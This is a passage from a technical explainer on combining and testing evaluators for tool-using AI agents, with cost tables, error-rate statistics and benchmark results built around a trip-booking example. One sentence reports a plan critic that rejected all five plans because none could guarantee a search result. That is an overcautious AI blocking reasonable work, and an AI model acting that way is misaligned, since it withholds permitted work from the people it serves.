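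An agent can often get evidence from outside the model. In the trip example, a calendar function determines the date. The critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) works in a copy of the agent's environment. Its prompt tells it to check the work so far against the live state of the apps before judging it, using tools as often as it needs but changing nothing. It then writes a critique and, if it finds a mistake, proposes a corrected next step. Even if a critic from the planner's model family misread the search result in the same way as the planner, it could use this access to open the hotel's page and find that the room is free only from Friday.

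New evidence can supply a fact the critic was missing, but it doesn't fix faulty reasoning about that fact. For example, a critic can open the right page and still misjudge whether the booking terms allow a late arrival.

### When a weaker outside critic is worse

An unrelated critic isn't automatically better than a relative. What matters is how much more often it accepts good plans than bad ones. Suppose the same-family critic accepts 90% of the planner's good plans and 43% of its bad ones, as in the example above. These three critics would have the following effect on the planner that succeeds 30% of the time:

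| Critic | Good plans accepted | Bad plans accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 90% | 43% | 47% |
| Outside, capable | 80% | 25% | 58% |
| Outside, weak | 60% | 35% | 42% |

The weak critic from outside the planner's model family accepts fewer bad plans than the critic from the same family, but it rejects so many good ones that its precision is lower. The agent also has to write more plans before one passes.

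Kim and colleagues show what happens when a critic judges by its own answer. They used each model's answers in turn as the answer key for all the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because they shared some of its mistakes, and underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever it had erred. If the planner solves 90% of tasks and such a critic solves 60%, the critic can accept at most two-thirds of the planner's correct answers.

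Weak members can also make a panel less accurate. Liu found that voting didn't beat the best single member when the models differed greatly in strength. On AIME 2024, leaving out either Qwen or DeepSeek raised the panel's accuracy from 70% to 77%, although that is only two more problems solved.

How much the critic's strength matters depends on the task. For MMLU questions, Gorbett and Jana found that an unrelated model of the same size was enough, and that a larger gap in ability didn't make the warning signal more accurate. For trivia questions without a source text, the critic's knowledge mattered more. When a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote the answers, an 8-billion-parameter relative scored wrong answers as more suspicious than correct ones 94% of the time. The figure was 74% for Qwen2.5-7B, an unrelated model that answered fewer of the questions correctly, and 84% for the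 small model's own uncertainty.

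## Combining evaluators and testing them before use

The trip agent needs more than one evaluator because a constraint checker can't assess whether a hotel suits an elderly parent, and a critic may miss a wrong date that the checker would always catch. Their combined performance depends on the order in which they run and on which of them can overrule the others.

### Cheap exact checks first

Constraint checkers usually run first, followed by tests that run something or look something up, and then step scorers or critics for whatever no rule covers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends using an exact check wherever one exists and keeping model judges for the rest. One reason is cost. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that checking citations with language models costs about 100 times as much per entry as with rule-based tools.

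Suppose the agent has drafted 1,000 trips for various users, and 200 of them are good. Of the 800 bad ones, 500 break a written rule, 180 rely on a price or room that is no longer available, and 120 include a hotel that doesn't suit the traveller. Running the constraint checker costs almost nothing, looking up the price and room again costs €0.002, and a critic call costs €0.02.

| Evaluator | Trips judged | Good trips left | Bad trips left | Cost |
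|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 200 | 800 | |
| Constraint checker | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | €0.01 |
| Fresh lookup | 500 | 190 | 130 | €1.00 |
| Critic | 320 | 171 | 26 | €6.40 |

The lookup misses 10 outdated trips and loses 10 good ones to timeouts. The critic accepts 90% of good trips and 20% of bad ones. Together, the three evaluators raise precision from 20% to 87% for €7.41. The critic alone would cost €20 and accept 180 good trips and 160 bad ones, a precision of 53%. Running the critic first would leave the same 197 trips but cost about €20.50.

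The best order for two evaluators depends on the cost $c$ of each verdict and the share $r$ of plans that each rejects. Running A before B costs $c_A + (1-r_A)c_B$ per plan. This is cheaper than the reverse order if

$$\frac{c_A}{r_A} < \frac{c_B}{r_B}$$

so the evaluator with the lowest cost per rejection should go first. The rule assumes that each evaluator rejects the same share of plans in either order.

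The example probably overstates the critic's accuracy. The bad trips that reach it have already passed two other checks, and they may be harder to judge than bad trips in general. If the critic accepts half of them instead of 20%, precision falls from 87% to 72%. The developer should therefore measure the critic's error rates on plans that have already passed the cheaper checks.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) counted how many corrections came from program checks and how many from a critic model in an agent that answered questions by searching documents. The agent and the critic both used Llama 3.1 8B. A correction meant that a rejected answer was replaced by a different one that passed. Program checks led to eight of the nine corrections, and the critic led to one. The pilot had only five questions, so these numbers are weak evidence.

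The critic caught only one mistake, when the agent submitted a placeholder instead of an answer. Three lines of code were enough to detect that mistake in future. Afoud and Wu recommend running a critic during development and writing a program check for each mistake it catches repeatedly. A second critic, which judged plans, rejected all five because they did not guarantee what a search would return. No plan can guarantee that, so rewriting them was pointless.

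Some program checks are uncertain too. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested checks on 9,930 shell commands before they ran. Checks for bad syntax and missing programs caught half of the invalid commands and rejected none of the 1,986 valid ones. Comparing each option with the tool's help text raised detection to 95.8% but flagged 10% of valid commands, because the program had failed to extract some real options. Althoubi recommends that the exact checks block a command and the help-text check only warn the agent. A check typically takes about 2.5 milliseconds.

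Critic calls are expensive enough that an agent may need to ration them. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found that model-based verification of a single output could multiply its cost by up to 53, and that more expensive methods weren't always more accurate. To find the steps most worth checking, they planted faults in one step at a time across more than 100 workflows and reran the later steps. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first. Among the steps in between, those that combined several inputs were the most vulnerable. These results suggest that the trip agent should check the final booking first, then its reading of the request, then the step that combines flight and hotel.

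### When evaluators disagree

A critic should be able to reject a plan that the constraint checker passed, because the checker covers only its own rules, but it should not be able to accept a plan that the checker rejected. If the checker is complete, every plan it rejects is invalid, so overruling it can only let errors through. In the example above, a critic that could overrule the checker would accept 100 of the 500 trips that break a rule, and no additional good ones.

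A checker that is sound but not complete rejects some valid plans. Suppose it had wrongly rejected 10 good trips along with the 500 bad ones. If the critic could overrule the checker, it would recover nine good trips but also accept 100 bad ones, and the system could no longer guarantee that its output follows the rules. Kambhampati and colleagues avoid this in LLM-Modulo by requiring approval from every hard critic. If a critic repeatedly marks the same kind of rejected plan as valid, the developer should examine the rule that rejected it, correct the rule if necessary and run the checker again.

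A person should decide when the user's requirements conflict, when a rule looks wrong, or when the agent can't find a fact it needs. The user should also decide questions of taste. Before an irreversible action, the user should confirm anything that only a critic has approved. In the example, 26 of the 197 approved trips (13%) are bad. If a bad trip is worthless to the user and costs €580 with no refund, the expected loss is about €77 per booking, far more than a minute of the user's time is likely to be worth. The agent needs to ask only once, just before it pays.

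### Testing on the planner's own steps

An evaluator's error rates depend on the plans it judges, so a developer needs to measure them on the agent's own output:

1. Run the planner with the search method that the finished agent will use, and save every candidate, including the rejected ones.
2. Draw a sample from many tasks, with enough bad steps of each type and at each depth.
3. Label the steps using people, exact checks or real outcomes, without showing anyone the evaluator's verdicts.
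4. Run the evaluator on the same steps, with the prompt and information it will have in use.
5. Report the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate for each type of step and each depth.
6. Repeat the test whenever the planner or the evaluator changes.

The developer can't measure false rejections without the rejected candidates. The search abandoned these candidates before their outcomes were known, so the developer has to continue some of them, using a copy of the environment if the steps have side effects.

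The labels used to test a critic shouldn't come from its own model family, which may share its mistakes. In ToolPRMBench, two of the models tested had also helped to filter the test pairs. The same problem can arise when the labels and the checker depend on the same program. Althoubi used the shell's own parser both to confirm that commands had bad syntax and to detect them in the test, so perfect detection was guaranteed.

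A new critic can first run in the background, where its verdicts don't affect the agent. In *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a model checker ran this way on exactly the same inputs as a program, so the two could be compared directly. An unreadable verdict counted as no objection, because a monitor without a verdict would not have stopped anything. If a harness blocks the plan when a verdict is unreadable, the test should count that verdict as a rejection.

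An evaluator's overall false acceptance rate can hide a dangerous weakness on one type of step. Suppose an evaluator accepts 20 of 200 bad steps, or 10%. If it accepts 2 of 150 bad searches but 18 of 50 bad payments, its false acceptance rate for payments is 36%. Step scorers also need to be tested for calibration. In a well-calibrated scorer, about 80% of the steps that score 0.8 are good. *SWE-RM* (2025) finds that a scorer's quality depends on calibration as well as on how well it picks the best candidate.

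### What 60 correct rejections can prove

Suppose the evaluator rejects all 60 bad steps in the test. Its measured false acceptance rate is zero, but an evaluator with a true rate of 5% would also get this result fairly often:

$$(1-0.05)^{60} \approx 4.6\%$$

At 95% confidence, the test rules out only false-acceptance rates above about 4.9%. In general, if an evaluator accepts none of $n$ bad steps, the upper limit on its false-acceptance rate is about $3/n$, so a developer needs about 300 bad steps to show that the rate is below 1%.

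The remaining uncertainty matters most for weak planners. If a planner succeeds 5% of the time, and an evaluator accepts 90% of its good plans and 5% of its bad ones, only 49% of the accepted plans are good.

These limits assume that the steps are independent. Sixty bad steps from six runs provide less evidence than 60 from different tasks, because one misunderstanding can cause many of them. Althoubi allowed for this by resampling whole tools instead of single commands. This gave a 95% interval of 7.8% to 12.2% for the 10% false alarm rate, compared with about 8.7% to 11.3% if every command were treated as independent.

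### AgentProcessBench

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) released *AgentProcessBench*, a human-labelled test set for agents that use tools. Five planners, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5, each attempted the same 200 tasks, which covered document questions, web research, function calls and customer service. This produced 1,000 runs with 8,509 steps. Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps.

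A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, −1 if it is wrong or harmful, and 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect. The neutral label covers exploration, such as opening a sensible web address that turns out to be unavailable. After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If the trip agent misreads Thursday as 11 December, its hotel search for that date gets −1, even though the search works.

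The annotators could see suggested labels from three models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2, which were also among the models tested. A separate group relabelled 100 runs without suggestions and agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The suggestions may therefore have influenced some labels, but probably not most.

Fan and colleagues then had 20 models label the steps. Step accuracy is the share of labels that match the human ones. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the model finds the first wrong step, or correctly finds none. The table gives step accuracy across all steps, then first-error accuracy across all runs.

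| Evaluator | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% / 55.0% | 81.6% / 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 71.4% / 56.8% | 75.9% / 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% / 61.1% | |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% / 55.2% | 72.8% / 59.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% / 58.3% | 71.0% / 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B (2507) | 65.0% / 43.9% | 68.5% / 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1% / 40.7% | 63.2% / 46.0% |
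| Qwen3-4B (2507) | 58.9% / 44.4% | 60.0% / 44.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% / 38.9% | 58.8% / 44.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% / 42.1% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.3% / 40.2% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% / 37.5% | |

Step accuracy overstates how well an evaluator judges steps, because most steps are correct. Based on the label shares, an evaluator that marked every step +1 (correct) would be right about 63% of the time, more often than any of the Llama or Qwen3-4B models. Fan and colleagues found that the best closed model, Gemini 3 Flash, and the best open model, Qwen3-30B, both gave +1 too often, especially Qwen3-30B. Both had the most trouble with neutral steps, which they often marked as correct.

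On the longest quarter of runs, step accuracy fell by 4 to 13 points and first-error accuracy by 11 to 22. The first error was often at the first step in document questions and web research, but tended to come later in customer service. An average over all depths would show neither the drop on long runs nor this difference between tasks.

The evaluators also chose among eight attempts at each web research task, using their verdict on the final result, the share of steps they marked +1, or both. When using both, the evaluator first kept the attempts it rated as successful, then chose among them by their share of +1 steps.

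| Evaluator | Final verdict | Share of good steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 47.2% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 35.9% | 49.1% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 45.3% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 56.6% | 54.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 54.7% | 58.5% |

A majority vote solved 49.1% of the tasks and an oracle solved 77.4%. Two of the five evaluators did no better than the vote, even with both signals. The percentages imply a set of 53 tasks, so DeepSeek's improvement from 56.6% to 64.2% is only four tasks. Without the propagation rule, DeepSeek with reasoning fell from 64.2% to 50.9% and Gemini fell from 58.5% to 52.8%, while DeepSeek without reasoning rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. Tracing the effects of an error seems to help only if the evaluator can find the error.

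Developers should not use these accuracies as error rates for a search, because the steps were labeled according to what the agent knew at the time. In a search, the evaluator has to predict whether the partial plan can still succeed.

### Comparing whole systems

Accuracy on labelled steps doesn't show whether the complete agent solves more tasks. To find out, the developer runs four versions on the same tasks:

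- **No evaluator:** the planner spends the whole budget itself, for instance on several attempts and a majority vote.
- **Random choice:** the search runs as usual, but random verdicts replace the evaluator's.
- **Chosen evaluator:** the search runs as it would in use.
- **Oracle:** the search uses the answer key and pays the same price per verdict as the chosen evaluator.

All four need the same total budget, including the evaluator's calls. If an attempt costs 10 cents and judging it costs 5, then 90 cents buys six judged attempts or nine unjudged ones. Comparing six attempts of each kind would make the evaluator look better than it is.

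Because every version attempts the same tasks, the comparison should be paired. Two versions differ only on tasks that one solves and the other fails. Suppose a system solves 100 of 200 tasks without an evaluator and 112 with one. If the evaluator gains 20 tasks and loses 8, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. If it gains 56 and loses 44, the probability is about 27%. Both cases have a net gain of 12 tasks, but only the first is reasonably clear evidence that the evaluator helps.

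Some of the tasks should have no solution, as in the earlier study in which agents rarely recognised such tasks. Any plan the system returns for one of these tasks is a false acceptance. The developer should report correct results, wrong results and refusals separately, as Afoud and Wu do. Under a single success rate, an agent that says it can't find a trip would score the same as one that books the wrong trip.

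### Finding the fault

Another comparison, in which the oracle chooses among independent attempts instead of guiding the search, helps locate a problem. The three invented systems below all solve 33% of tasks with their evaluator, but for different reasons.

| System | No evaluator | Random choice | Chosen evaluator | Oracle in the search | Oracle over independent attempts | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
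| A | 30% | 29% | 33% | 36% | 37% | Planner |
| B | 30% | 29% | 33% | 65% | 66% | Evaluator |
| C | 30% | 22% | 33% | 38% | 65% | Search |

In system A, even an oracle rarely finds a good plan, so a better evaluator could add at most 3 points. The developer should improve the planner or give it better information. In system B, the planner often proposes good plans, but the evaluator doesn't select them. If that evaluator did well on labelled steps, the test set probably lacks the kinds of steps that the search reaches, so the developer should label some of those.

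System C's planner can solve many of the tasks, but the search prevents it from doing so. The search may stop too early, generate too few options at each step or use up its compute on near-duplicates. Choosing at random scores lower than using no evaluator, which also suggests that the search itself does harm.

Saved candidates make the same diagnosis possible for a single failed task. If none of them is good, the planner failed. If the evaluator rejected a good one, the evaluator failed. If the evaluator accepted a good one but the budget ran out before the plan was complete, the search failed. Tools can also cause failures. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, the agent reached all the paragraphs it needed in only 25% of runs, which limited every version of the system.

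Comparing success rates with an oracle's also puts different studies on a common scale. In the patch-selection experiment by Jain and colleagues, selecting patches with tests alone closed 31% of the gap in success rate between a single attempt and an oracle, and combining tests with a learned scorer closed 55%.

### Screening ideas before expensive runs

In some tasks the agent has a reliable evaluator that is too slow to use often. For example, an agent that improves machine-learning programs can test any idea by training a model, but a run can take hours. The agent can save time by using a critic to choose which ideas to test, then using the training results to decide which ones to keep. If the critic accepts a bad idea, the agent wastes a run but doesn't produce a wrong answer.

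In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, an early test of whether models can compare programs without running them, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two programs and a report on the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning predicted the better program 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 31.1% when the task was to choose the best program from a longer list.

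In *Verify Less, Evolve More* (October 2026), Bai, Zhang and colleagues trained critics to judge ideas before anyone ran them. A critic reads descriptions of the current program and a proposed change, compares them on criteria written for the task, and predicts whether the change will improve the result, leave it the same or make it worse. Another model writes the descriptions and leaves out persuasive claims. The training labels came from real runs.

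On about 1,500 test ideas, critics built on Qwen-3.5 with 9 and 35 billion parameters were right 60.7% and 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The comparison puts Gemini at a disadvantage because it had misjudged about two-thirds of the test ideas in all of its first eight attempts, compared with 56% of the full collection. Weighting the results to match the collection gives about 51% for Gemini and 65% for the larger critic. Always predicting an improvement would be right about 58% of the time on the full collection.

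Even this modest accuracy helped in a search. Gemini proposed 16 changes at a time, the critic judged each one 16 times, and the agent ran only the change with the best average verdict. Each version had 30 real runs per task.

| Evaluator | Average score, 11 fields | Average score, 20 tasks not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, untrained | 39.2 | 32.5 |
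| Qwen-3.5-9B, trained | 41.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B, trained | 41.4 | 34.2 |

Almost half of the smaller critic's gain across the 11 fields came from language-model tasks, on which the untrained version did just as well. The versions had the same number of real runs, but their total compute differed because screening required up to 256 critic verdicts per run.

Bai and colleagues also used the critics to train the model that proposes ideas. If at least 13 of the 16 verdicts on an idea agreed, the majority verdict served as the reward. Otherwise, they tested the idea in a real run. Only 36.3% of ideas needed a real run, which the researchers count as 2.75 times as many scored ideas per real run. As a result, 10,000 real runs supported about 110 training steps instead of 40. The smaller proposer's average score reached 25.2, compared with 19.6 when every idea had a real run. The researchers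 don't claim a saving in total computing, because the critics need computing too.

Whether screening saves money depends mainly on the price of a run. If a run costs $C$, a critic's verdict costs $c$, and the critic accepts a share $s$ of ideas, the cost of finding one improvement is

$$\frac{C + c/s}{\text{precision}}$$

Suppose 30% of ideas are improvements, and a critic that costs €0.50 per verdict accepts 70% of those and 40% of the others. It accepts 49% of all ideas, and 43% of the accepted ideas are improvements. If a run to test an idea costs €20, screening lowers the cost of finding an improvement from €67 to €49. If a run costs €1, screening raises it from €3.33 to €4.71, so the agent should test every idea without screening.

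The agent in *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also considers how long a real run would take when deciding whether to trust a prediction. A 4-billion-parameter model predicts everything a program would print, including error messages and scores, and was right for 77.9% of 1,700 new programs on familiar tasks. The agent runs a program for real if the model's confidence is low. It requires more confidence to accept a predicted crash than a predicted success, because a program that crashes usually does so within seconds, which makes the prediction quick to check. It never runs a program that the model predicts will time out. It always runs a program that the model predicts will set a new best score, whatever the confidence, because that program may become the final answer.
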